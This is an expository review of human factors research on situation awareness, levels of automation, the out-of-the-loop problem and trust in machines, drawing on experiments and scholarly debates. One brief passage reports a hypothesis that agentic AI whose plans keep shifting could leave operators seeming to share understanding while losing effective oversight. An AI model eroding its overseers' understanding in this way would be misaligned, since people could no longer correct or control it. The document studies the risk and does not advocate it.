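In Mica Endsley's account, a team has good situation awareness if every member has the information their own role requires. Shared situation awareness concerns only the information that two or more members need. For example, a robot operator and an incident commander must both know that a stairwell is unstable, but the commander can usually ignore the robot's battery level. Researchers can measure shared awareness by pausing the task and asking both people the same questions. Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis found that shared awareness measured with SAGAT predicted team performance. Many researchers use "team" and "shared" awareness interchangeably.

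Other researchers place awareness in the whole system of people, tools and displays, and call it distributed situation awareness. When the robot searched three rooms while its radio was down, its log held information that the operator lacked. On Endsley's account, the operator's awareness was incomplete, whereas on the distributed account, the system had the information but had not delivered it to the person who needed it. The second description leads more directly to a design change, but it makes measurement harder because researchers cannot ask a whole system SAGAT questions.

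A machine may also need to be aware of its human partner. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition based on the same three levels. The machine would detect signals about the task and the person, model the task and the person's intentions, and anticipate future events and the person's responses. For a search robot, perception might mean detecting that the operator has looked away from the screen, comprehension might mean inferring that the operator wrongly believes room 14 is clear, and projection might mean expecting the operator to take over at the stairwell. An experimenter could freeze the mission and check the robot's records against the facts, much as SAGAT does with people. Physiological sensors might supply some of the information, but the results from unseen participants suggest that a robot would learn little from these sensors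 about an operator it had just met.

In *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) argue that machines cannot develop shared awareness with people because they lack a wide enough range of responses, cannot reason about what would have happened if things had been different, and have no equivalent of pain and pleasure signals to warn them when something is going badly. The second reason is less convincing now that AI models routinely answer what-if questions. The third matters only if awareness requires something like feeling. A robot can keep accurate information about its operator without feeling anything, and coordination depends mainly on that information.

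### Is situation awareness only a label?

The concept has had serious critics for more than twenty years. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that human factors research relies on "folk models", common-sense ideas that sound scientific. They made three charges against such models:

- A folk model replaces one broad label with another and does not break it down into things that researchers can measure.
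- No observation could prove it false.
- People apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

Dekker and Hollnagel's main example was complacency, the idea that people stop checking automation that usually works, but their argument applies equally to situation awareness. Suppose a crew flies into a hillside and investigators conclude that the crew had lost situation awareness. If their only evidence is the crash itself, the explanation is circular and would fit any crash. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to rely less on inferred mental states and study characteristics of performance instead.

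Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied that a large body of experimental evidence supports the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust. They argued that researchers can measure each through behaviour, physiology and self-report, that all three are distinct from performance, and that claims about them can be proved false. They also considered the three concepts valuable for predicting how people and systems perform.

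The reply answers the first charge, at least for SAGAT, which measures awareness with specific questions that have right and wrong answers. It also answers the charge of circularity in experiments, because an experimenter can score awareness before knowing how the task turns out and might find that people with high scores perform no better. But accident investigators cannot go back and freeze the task to ask questions, so when they infer lost awareness from the outcome alone, their reasoning is still circular. Better measurement also cannot stop people from stretching the term, which was the third charge.

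Bakdash and colleagues (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between situation awareness and performance, so awareness accounted for about 7% of the variation in performance. Individual effects could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. They concluded that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. Yuan, Zhao and Jia (2026), in *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, synthesised 87 studies and described the association with performance as moderate.

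Defenders of the concept do not accept the weaker result. *Human factors and ergonomics: a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) accuses recent critics of cherry-picking evidence, says that the 2008 reply "thoroughly debunked" Dekker and Hollnagel's critique, and disputes the work by Bakdash and his co-authors. But an argument from 2008 cannot settle the strength of a correlation found later. There is also a tension between claiming that awareness is separate from performance and claiming that it predicts performance well, because if it predicted performance perfectly, the two would be hard to tell apart. A correlation of 0.26 is good evidence that they are separate, but weak support for using awareness to predict performance.

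The stakes are highest after accidents, when investigators and courts may blame an operator for "losing situation awareness". *Broken components versus broken systems*, a response to a later article by Dekker, keeps the concept but argues that systems lose situation awareness, not people. The altitude-limit experiment partly supports this view, because saying only that the pilots lost awareness would leave out the computer's design. But an account of only the system's loss of awareness would be just as incomplete, since two pilots recovered in time and a designer would want to know what they noticed.

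### When the machine's behaviour is open-ended

A pilot can learn a flight computer's fixed set of modes. Lou and his co-authors ask whether the concept of team situation awareness still applies to AI agents that choose and revise their own steps, produce explanations that are hard to check, and may behave differently after a software update or as their memory of the user grows. They think the three levels still describe what the person needs to know, although each becomes harder. Perception now includes noticing that the agent has changed its plan, comprehension includes understanding how it has divided up the task, and projection includes anticipating which goals it will favour when its goals conflict.

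Lou and colleagues are less confident that awareness will improve as the partners work together. Human teammates usually correct misunderstandings by comparing what they expected with what happened. But if the agent's plans and priorities keep changing, the person may be learning about behaviour the agent no longer shows. Lou and colleagues warn that repeated updating could increase a misunderstanding, and that the two could appear to share an understanding while the person loses effective oversight. These are hypotheses, because the paper is a research agenda and reports no experiment.

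Open-ended behaviour also causes a problem for SAGAT. The question "Which room will the robot enter next?" needs a correct answer, but the robot may not have decided at the moment of the freeze. Lou and his co-authors propose comparing the range of futures that each partner expects, which they call projection congruence. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 70% chance that the robot will take the stairwell next, a 20% chance that it will take the corridor and a 10% chance that it will turn back, while the robot's planner gives these options 20%, 70% and 10%. Adding up the smaller figure for each option gives an overlap of 50%. A low overlap would warn the operator of a surprise before it happened. A high overlap would be less informative, because both partners could expect the same thing and be wrong.

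## What are levels of automation, and what do higher levels cost?

To test whether people lose track of a machine as it takes over more of the work, researchers need some way of stating how much work it is doing. Most start from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale, which comes from a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. It has ten levels, which later writers usually give in roughly this form:

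| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
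| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

If a search robot suggests that a warm shape is a survivor and files the report once the operator agrees, it is at level 5 for that decision. It is at level 4 if the operator has to file the report.

The steps differ in kind as well as amount, because the scale combines who decides with what the person is told. If the operator does nothing, the computer's suggestion is refused at level 5 but accepted at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the computer always decides, and the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out afterwards.

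### Four stages of a task

The scale is about decisions, but a machine can also help with the work before and after a decision. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed that designers consider four stages separately, modelled loosely on how a person processes information:

1. Information acquisition: gathering and filtering data.
2. Information analysis: combining the data into an assessment of the situation.
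3. Action selection: choosing what to do.
4. Action implementation: doing it.

Each stage has its own level of automation. Hospital equipment shows how this works, because machines can flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and deliver it through an infusion pump. An invented system for an intensive care ward might have this profile:

| Stage | What the system does | Level |
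|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Records pulse, blood pressure and oxygen continuously, and sounds an alarm if any is abnormal | High |
| Information analysis | Lists three possible diagnoses and leaves the doctor to decide between them | Low |
| Action selection | Recommends one drug and dose for the doctor's chosen diagnosis | Medium |
| Action implementation | Runs the pump by itself once the doctor approves the dose | High |

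A full description of a system's automation gives four separate levels, which are partly independent of each other. For example, a doctor could accept an automatic diagnosis and choose the treatment alone, or make the diagnosis alone and let software choose the treatment.

### When one system is more automated than another

Experimenters use the degree of automation to rank the systems they compare. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues counted one system as more automated than another if, with everything else equal, it had a higher level of automation within a stage, automated a later stage, or both.

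Suppose the hospital changes its pump so that it starts without waiting for approval. The new system is more automated than the old one, because it matches the old one at three stages and exceeds it at the fourth. Other systems are harder to rank. Suppose one makes a firm diagnosis automatically but offers no advice on treatment, while another only lists possible diagnoses but also suggests several treatments. The first is more automated at the diagnosis stage, and the second is more automated at the later treatment stage. Ranking them would require a scale that weighs automation at one stage against automation at another. Onnasch and colleagues were not confident that anybody had produced such a scale or could produce one. None of the experiments they analysed needed one, but a hospital choosing between two real products might.

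Even where systems can be ranked, the ranking gives only their order. The gap between the first and second may be trivial and the gap between the second and third huge.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

The main worry about high degrees of automation is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people struggle to detect a failure and take over after a machine has been doing the work. Endsley says the person has to notice that something has failed and then work out what state the system is in. Either step can take longer than the situation allows.

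Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this with a route-choice task and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a recommendation. The system's level of control varied across five conditions. In the first, participants chose routes without help. In the second, the system recommended a route. In the third, it chose a route and asked for consent, and in the fourth, it went ahead with its choice unless the participant vetoed it. In the fifth, it ran without any involvement from the participant. The system then failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves.

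People who had worked with the automation took longer to decide after it failed, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. Situation awareness dropped most under full automation and less at intermediate levels, and the drop affected comprehension more than perception. Participants' workload ratings did not differ reliably between conditions, so fatigue from harder work is an unlikely explanation.

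Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. A person who has to choose a route thinks through the alternatives, while a person who watches a program choose can read the same screen without doing so. This fits memory research showing that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read. The explanation is still an inference, because the experiment varied the level of control and did not vary passivity separately. Other possible causes include lapses of attention, loss of practice and changes in the machine's feedback.

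The results suggested that designers should choose a medium level of automation, which would give most of the benefit without the loss of situation awareness.

### What eighteen experiments found

Onnasch and colleagues tested that rule more broadly. They looked for what Wickens calls the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. If the effect is real, more automation should improve performance while the machine works and worsen it when the machine fails.

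The analysis had to cope with experiments on very different tasks, from air traffic control to managing a life-support system, and few of them reported the size of their effects. The researchers therefore worked with rankings:

1. They found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation.
2. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree, with manual control at 0.
3. They ranked the same systems by each outcome, such as performance or workload. Two systems received different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant. Otherwise they tied.
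4. They calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, using a statistic called Kendall's tau.
5. They averaged tau over the experiments and tested whether the average differed from zero in the direction they had predicted.

Kendall's tau compares the systems in pairs. If *C* is the number of pairs that come in the same order in both rankings, *D* the number that come in opposite orders and *N* the total number of pairs, then

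τ = (*C* − *D*) / *N*

Three systems make three pairs. If performance improves with every increase in degree, all three pairs agree and τ is 1. If the middle system performs best and the most automated one comes second, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. When there are ties, the denominator is corrected. If the most automated system beats the other two and those two tie, two pairs agree (*C* = 2) and none disagree (*D* = 0), so the corrected value is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82. A value of −1 means the orders are exactly reversed.

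These were the main results:

| Outcome | Experiments | In the predicted direction | Average τ | One-tailed *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 12 | +0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Manual performance after a failure | 9 | 5 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 5 | −0.294 | 0.049 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | 6 | −0.242 | 0.056 |

The benefit in routine conditions is well supported. People also did somewhat better on secondary tasks while the automation was working (τ = +0.291, *p* = 0.042), presumably because they had more attention to spare. However, five of the eight experiments that measured secondary task performance found no relationship.

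The evidence for the costs is weaker than the 2014 paper suggests. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if degree of automation made no difference. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only results in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests, which allow for an effect in either direction, would double the *p*-values to about 0.06 for manual performance, 0.10 for awareness and 0.11 for workload, all above the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper's critical values correspond to a threshold of 0.10. A one-tailed test is defensible when a theory has predicted the direction beforehand, as this one had, but earlier experiments had found awareness rising with automation, so an effect in the other direction was a real possibility.

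The method could also have hidden part of the effect. It treats every non-significant difference as a tie, so a small experiment with a real effect that does not reach significance contributes a zero. Tau also measures only the consistency of an ordering, so an experiment in which failures delayed people by two seconds and one in which they delayed people by two minutes could both score −1.

Several experiments found the opposite. The strongest exception for awareness was Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which used a task with continually changing demands. Its values were +0.60 for awareness and +0.80 for workload, so people with more automation knew more about the situation but felt they were working harder. Another experiment, on planning routes for uncrewed aircraft, had a value of −0.82 for routine performance,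 so people did worse with more automation even when it was working.

Endsley has since suggested that high automation gives people time to take in information, but that they lose this advantage when a second task competes for their attention. That may be right, but the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that the number of tasks made a difference. With so few experiments, this check could easily have missed a real effect. In the Endsley and Kiris experiment, however, people lost awareness even though they had only one task.

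Onnasch and colleagues rejected the rule that medium automation is best. In their data, each increase in the degree of automation seemed to bring both some added benefit and some added risk.

### The step from analysis to action

They did think the riskiest step was from automation that analyses information to automation that selects an action. A 2001 experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder shows why they thought so. Airline pilots used one of two aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft, which requires different responses on the wings and the tailplane. One aid identified where the ice was, and the other also recommended a response.

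Both aids helped when they were right. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, and worse still if the aid recommended actions. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch explain in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) that the pilots often followed the aid even though what they could feel through the aircraft contradicted it.

Six of the 18 experiments compared systems on either side of this step. In those six, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a failure, compared with −0.34 for the whole set. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people who no longer choose actions are much more vulnerable when the automation fails. They advised designers to keep operators involved in selecting and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual control is a serious concern.

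The figure of −0.90 is an average from only two of the six experiments, because the other four did not measure manual performance after a breakdown. The same three researchers ran both experiments, and two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis. Two results from one group cannot establish a general threshold, though this overlap is no reason to doubt either experiment.

One of the two, the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, raises another difficulty. In it, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The oxygen or nitrogen supply could develop any of nine faults, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor. Students had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand during the one-minute repair. One group had no aid. A second group's aid diagnosed the fault, a third group's also listed the necessary actions, and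 a fourth group's carried them out once the student confirmed them.

The aids improved performance and reduced workload. When an aid broke down, only students who had used the most automated one had trouble working without it. In this experiment, the problem appeared when the machine took over carrying out actions, one stage later than the supposed threshold. Students' tendency to accept the aid's diagnosis without enough checking did not depend on the degree of automation.

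An earlier experiment by Lorenz and others, on nearly the same task, found the reverse. It compared an aid that recommended actions with one that also performed them unless the person objected in time. After the aid failed completely, people who had used the more automated version did better, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. But the veto window gave them a fixed period for checking, and participants were also improving with practice, so it is hard to say how much the degree of automation contributed.

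Newer evidence further complicates the threshold. In an air traffic control simulation published in 2025, 192 people looked for conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to come too close together. A lower-degree aid highlighted conflicts and near misses but left people to resolve the conflicts, while a higher-degree aid resolved them. Each person experienced only one automation failure. This is closer to real work than most experiments, in which failures repeat and people become more alert after the first one.

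When the aid failed, the miss rate was 42 percentage points higher among people who had only the highlighting than among people who had only the automatic resolution. The lumberjack effect predicts the opposite, that failure of the higher-degree aid, the resolution, should be harder to handle. People with only the highlighting had apparently come to depend on it to tell them where to look. When people had both aids and only the resolution failed, the working highlights helped them notice 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had only the resolution. When both aids failed, they missed the problem more often than the resolution-only group.

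The ranking by degree cannot explain this result. It implies that highlighting should be safer, because highlighting is early-stage automation that leaves the choice of action to the person. But a person cannot choose what to do about two aircraft they never look at. Detecting failures may depend less on how much a machine does than on whether anything still directs the person's attention to the problem after the machine has gone wrong.

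### The challenge from the nuclear control room

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning study operators in realistic nuclear plant simulators. They doubt that the lumberjack effect extends to people doing complex work for which they have trained.

*Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) points out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four used military personnel with no expertise in the task. The four give little support to the predicted drawbacks. None found that awareness fell with more automation, and the only one that measured manual performance after a failure, with professional air traffic controllers, found no effect. However, a single experiment is very little evidence for or against these drawbacks.

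*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports their own main test. Eight licensed crews of three used a computer system that helps operators follow written procedures. The system had a manual version and three increasingly automated ones. In each scenario, a valve stuck open while the crew was testing the plant's pressure relief system. The crew had to notice this and close another valve to stop the loss of coolant. They then had to deal with further problems, such as a leak or an electrical fault, while the first valve was still stuck.

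More automation did not significantly affect crews' workload or how well or how fast they dealt with the failure. Their situation awareness was higher with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

The operators' own opinions did fit the prediction, according to Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. With more automation, crews felt that they cooperated less well with the system and had more difficulty carrying out the procedures. The slides describe three other nuclear studies. One of these, from a French simulator in 2002, found better routine performance with automated procedures and no loss of performance after failures. It was a weak test because most of the participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and they worked alone and were free to ignore the automated procedures.

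In 2020 Wickens, Onnasch and two co-authors published a reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, with five objections to the main experiment:

- The thing that failed was a valve in the plant. The procedure system, whose degree of automation varied, kept working, and a working aid might well help people manage a fault elsewhere.
- The measure of awareness was unsuitable. Operators rated the importance of various readings after the scenario, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
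- The researchers gave too little weight to the operators' own reports of being out of the loop.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- There was no measure of routine performance, so the experiment could test only half of the trade-off.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions, and the argument continued for several more years. They have a good answer to the first objection. The procedure system could not proceed while the valve was stuck, so it stopped helping when the crew most needed it. Equipment faults that leave automation unable to continue or working from wrong information are also common in real accidents. Endsley, who otherwise sides with Wickens, accepts that this kind of failure is representative.

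To increase the sample size, they added data from two more scenarios and still found no effect on response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70). They calculated that the larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect. That figure depends on the effect size they assumed, so the analysis could still have missed a small effect, but probably not a large one.

The objection about awareness is harder to answer. By the end of a scenario, operators may have worked out what went wrong and which readings were important, even if they did not understand this when the valve first stuck. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the stuck valve came up repeatedly and that experienced operators keep a running memory of such events. But the measure is still weak evidence of what crews knew at the moment of failure, so the reported improvement in awareness deserves little weight. The absence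 of an effect on performance is the more important finding, and it does not depend on this measure.

Endsley also argues that the trends in the other experiments with non-students point towards the lumberjack effect. Air traffic controllers, for example, tended to do worse with an unreliable aid than with none (*p* = 0.14). A study of route planning had only six participants, and another study of uncrewed aircraft had three in each condition, so neither had much chance of producing a significant result. These trends are mildly suggestive, but it would be inconsistent to excuse small samples when the trend supports the effect and object to a sample of eight crews when it does not.

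Wickens and colleagues conceded that it is still unclear whether the effect applies to complex work, which seems right. Laboratory experiments with novices show a trade-off, though the benefit is much better established than the drawback. Trained crews show no consistent pattern yet, perhaps because they can fall back on procedures, colleagues and long experience when a machine fails.

### Do levels help designers?

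A disagreement over what levels of automation are for underlies the argument about data. David Kaber, who had worked on levels with Endsley, started this disagreement with a position paper admitting that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results. He argued for keeping levels because they are handy and because human factors researchers have nothing better to offer designers, and he proposed research to develop more detailed models. He also pointed out that the car industry had adopted a six-level scale for automated driving.

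Jamieson and Skraaning found neither reason persuasive. They argued that a model that predicts poorly is not handy, and that the lack of a replacement does not justify keeping it. They traced the idea back to 1951 work on dividing tasks between people and machines, and called it "the Benjamin Button of human factors research", still in its infancy after 65 years. They also doubted that finer models would help, because these would need human performance data matching the specific conditions of each new design, and hardly any such data exist.

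Some practitioners have tried levels of automation and given them up. Several airlines began with policies that ranked levels of cockpit automation in a strict order, but dropped them after finding that pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions on and off separately, in combinations that don't fit such an order. At an oil industry workshop in 2014, the software architect Clinton Chapman said that a technical group on automated drilling had been reviewing the concept of levels for five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone in the room found it useful, and nobody said yes.

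A reanalysis of a 1998 nuclear study shows how hard it is to assign levels of automation in complicated work. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had written six scenarios and classified them by level. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check the classification against records of which automatic devices had been active and for how long. Counting the devices gave one answer, adding up their running time gave others, and including or excluding the operators' manual work changed the answer again, so they could justify almost any classification. The four-stage model would reduce the confusion somewhat, but it would not settle how to add up dozens of devices that start and stop at different times.

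Another objection is that levels describe who does what but not much about how the parties coordinate, and this would be true even if everyone agreed on the levels. Imagine two search robots that both ask for approval before entering a room, which puts them both at level 5. One shows the operator its route, its battery forecast and its reason for choosing that room over the next. The other shows a button marked "Approve". The two designs will probably lead to very different mistakes. Jamieson and Skraaning had this problem when they worked on concepts for highly automated nuclear plants. Research on levels gave them no useful guidance in deciding whether a crew should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that represents them all, and whether one operator should handle that exchange or the whole crew should be able to follow it.

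The objection is a little too strong for the original scale, whose upper levels distinguish between a computer that always reports what it has done and one that reports only when asked. But reporting afterwards is a small part of coordination, and the scale doesn't cover whether the person understands the report or what information the machine has about the person. Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw go further and attribute the out-of-the-loop results themselves to poor support for coordination.

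Defenders reply that a design guide can be useful without being complete. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), Wickens argued that researchers can address some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying the trade-off model in some respects and elaborating it in others. A NASA course still teaches engineers the model, in which more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. The course adds that designers can reduce the problems by making the automation's workings visible.

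Endsley defends the lumberjack effect as a claim about probabilities. She argues that more automation makes an out-of-the-loop failure more likely, but that whether one happens also depends on competing tasks, the display, training and other conditions, so a few experiments without the effect do not refute it. She cites a review of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, 58% of which involved reduced awareness from being out of the loop. These cases show that the problem occurs among professionals. But accident reports do not show how often it occurs, so they cannot show that it becomes more frequent as the degree of automation rises.

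Jamieson and Skraaning object that the model, as originally stated, predicts an effect of automation in general, and that its defenders bring in other conditions only when the effect fails to appear. This is a fair criticism of the theory, since a prediction that allows for any result is of little use. It matters less to a designer, who can treat the degree of automation as one risk factor among several. For example, the advice to keep people involved in choosing actions is easy to follow in many systems and could prevent a disaster in some of them, even though the evidence for an exact threshold is poor.

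Designers can also let the level change during a task. Jessica Johnson's *Teaming with Technology*, a meta-analysis of studies from 2000 to 2025, reports lower workload and moderate gains in performance when the division of work changes in this way. But choosing a level, whether fixed or changing, leaves most of the design still to do. At level 6, for example, the machine acts unless someone objects, and the engineer still has to decide how many seconds the operator has to object, what the screen shows in that time, and what happens if the operator is busy with something else.

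## What is trust in a machine, and when is it well placed?

A machine that acts unless someone objects gives its operator a few seconds to check what it is about to do. Whether the operator checks depends partly on how much they trust the machine. Most research on trust in machines starts from one of two definitions.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on an expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not anyone can monitor or control that party. Their model concerns people at work and gives three grounds for trust: ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles that person accepts). A junior employee would be taking a risk by confessing a mistake to a mentor who is able and honest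 but has no attachment to that employee. A kind mentor who doesn't understand the company could also do damage by mentioning the mistake to the wrong person.

Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, and employees respond by keeping bad news to themselves.

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. They argue that beliefs about a machine shape a person's attitude to it, the attitude shapes what the person intends to do, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is an intention and so one step closer to action.

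When the stakes are high, a person may trust a machine by one definition but not the other. Suppose a search-robot operator thinks the heat sensor is excellent but won't leave any room of a nursery unchecked based on its readings. The operator trusts the sensor by Lee and See's definition but, for this job, not by the definition of trust as willingness. The willingness definition is more useful for teamwork because it accounts for what the person stands to lose.

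On either definition, trust differs from reliance, which is what the person does, and from trustworthiness, which is how far the machine deserves trust. Lee and See give examples of misuse, which is relying on a machine too much, and disuse, which is relying on it too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. A person's level of trust is only one cause of misuse or disuse. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on.

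### Can a machine be benevolent?

Lee and See replace Mayer and colleagues' three grounds with performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). Performance corresponds closely to ability, and process fairly well to integrity. Purpose is a weaker substitute for benevolence. Lee and See concede that automation has no intentions, so it cannot be loyal or wish anyone well. They answer that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, and that an operator can ask whether the designers had the present job in mind.

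Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust applies only when the trusting person perceives the other party as acting with volition. Someone who treats a talking robot as though it had intentions meets that condition, even if the robot has none.

It makes more sense to ask about the benevolence of the people behind a machine than about that of the machine itself. A navigation app might be accurate and its method public, while its owner takes money to send drivers past certain restaurants. A driver can reasonably ask whose interests the app serves without assuming that it has a mind. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) leave out benevolence and treat trust as a matter of capability, predictability and integrity. They want people to make the moral judgements, so a robot that has to choose between watching a target building and helping a civilian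 to leave should pass the decision to a human teammate.

People also delegate to machines and to each other on somewhat different grounds. Lee and See describe an experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which participants could hand over a pump to an automatic controller or to someone they believed was another operator. The same controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants who thought that others saw them as less trustworthy were more likely to delegate to the supposed operator, but not to the machine. This may be because people feel solely responsible for the result when they work with a machine, but feel they share responsibility when they work with a colleague.

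### Knowing when to rely

How much a person trusts a machine overall can be a poor guide to how well the team will do. Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time in good conditions and 60% of the time in bad ones, and each occurs half the time. The person working alone is right 75% of the time in both.

| When the person relies on the machine | Correct in good conditions | Correct in bad conditions | Correct overall |
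|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Never | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half the time, on a coin toss | 82.5% | 67.5% | 75% |
| Only in good conditions | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Only in bad conditions | 75% | 60% | 67.5% |

The bottom three rows involve the same amount of reliance, but their results differ by up to 15 percentage points. If *a* is the share of good-condition cases in which the person relies on the machine and *b* is the share of bad-condition cases, then

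overall accuracy = 75% + 7.5% × (*a* − *b*)

Raising *a* and *b* by the same amount does not change accuracy, so training people to rely on this machine more or less often in general would have no effect. Helping them tell the two conditions apart would improve accuracy. An operator who recognises the conditions correctly 80% of the time, and relies on the machine accordingly, has *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.2 and reaches 79.5% accuracy.

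The numbers in this example were chosen so that the overall amount of reliance makes no difference to accuracy. It would matter if the machine were right 95% of the time in good conditions and 70% in bad ones, because always relying on it would then give 82.5%, well above the person's 75%. Relying on it only in good conditions would still be better, at 85%.

Lee and See name three ways in which trust can match a machine's capability. Calibration is how closely the level of trust matches capability, where overtrust is too much trust and distrust is too little. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Specificity is whether trust is tied to a particular function and moment. For example, an operator might trust a robot's steering more than its heat sensor, and trust the sensor less in a hot building. Someone who always expects the machine in the example to be right 75% of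 the time is correct about its average but gains nothing from it, because their trust has no resolution.

Air traffic controllers trust their tools selectively in this way. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, observed two British operations rooms and interviewed controllers about tools such as software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. Controllers learn from experience and from colleagues which unusual cases a tool handles badly. When in doubt, they check it against other tools, and they are taught never to base a decision on tools alone. Unlike these controllers, a rescue worker with an unfamiliar robot has not had years to learn which cases it handles badly.

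### Measuring trust

Researchers measure trust through questionnaires, behaviour and physiological signals. One widely used questionnaire, which Schaefer published in 2016, has 14 items. Behavioural measures include how often a person relies on the machine, how often they step in and how long they take to decide. Physiological measures include brain activity, heart rate, sweating and eye movements.

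The measures often disagree, partly because they capture different links in Lee and See's chain. A questionnaire measures an attitude, while reliance is an action that also depends on workload, time and the person's confidence in their own skill. In one study that Lee and See cite, people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to leave the automated aids unused. In another, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%, so choosing operators for their low scores would have favored those who missed more failures.

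Each type of measure also has its own faults. Webb and Hunt point out that people interpret the words in questionnaires differently and have different ideas of what a robot is. Physiological signals are ambiguous; for example, someone may look at a robot for longer because they feel either secure or uncertain.

Webb, Hunt and their co-workers have tried movement as a less intrusive measure of trust. They tracked 22 people who each worked with two robots in a test area of about 200 square metres, and interrupted communication with the robots in one condition. Changes in trust, as measured by questionnaire, correlated with how closely people's movements synchronised with those of the robot they used most. One participant said of the lost communication, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." A correlation among 22 people cannot show whether trust produces synchrony, synchrony produces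 trust, or lost communication disrupts both.

The most informative measure for safety is often how frequently people rely on the machine when it is right and, separately, when it is wrong. In the worked example, a total count of reliance would not distinguish the best strategy from the worst.

### How trust changes with experience

Most questionnaires give one reading at the end of an experiment, but trust changes as people watch a machine succeed and fail. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, model this with a Beta distribution, a probability curve over values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Roughly, α represents the person's good experience of the machine and β the bad. The predicted level of trust is the mean of the curve:

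trust = α / (α + β)

After each success, the model adds a fixed amount *w*ₛ to α. After each failure, it adds *w*𝒇 to β. Suppose that *w*ₛ = 1 and *w*𝒇 = 2, and that a person starts with α = 8 and β = 2, so that trust is 0.80. One failure raises β to 4, and trust drops to 8/12, or 0.67. One success then raises it only to 9/13, or 0.69. The machine needs eight successes in a row after the failure to bring trust back to 16/20, or 0.80.

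Part of this imbalance would exist even if the person gave successes and failures equal weight. With both weights at 1, trust would fall from 0.80 to 0.73 after the failure, and four successes would restore it. When a person already expects success, another success changes their estimate only slightly, so high trust will fall faster than it rises even without any bias against the machine. Doubling the weight on failures doubles the number of successes needed.

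The model also predicts where trust will settle. If the machine's reliability is *r*, trust approaches

*r w*ₛ / (*r w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) *w*𝒇)

For a machine that is right 90% of the time, the weights above give 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82. If trust and reliability are on the same scale, a person who counts failures double will continue to undertrust the machine slightly, however long they use it.

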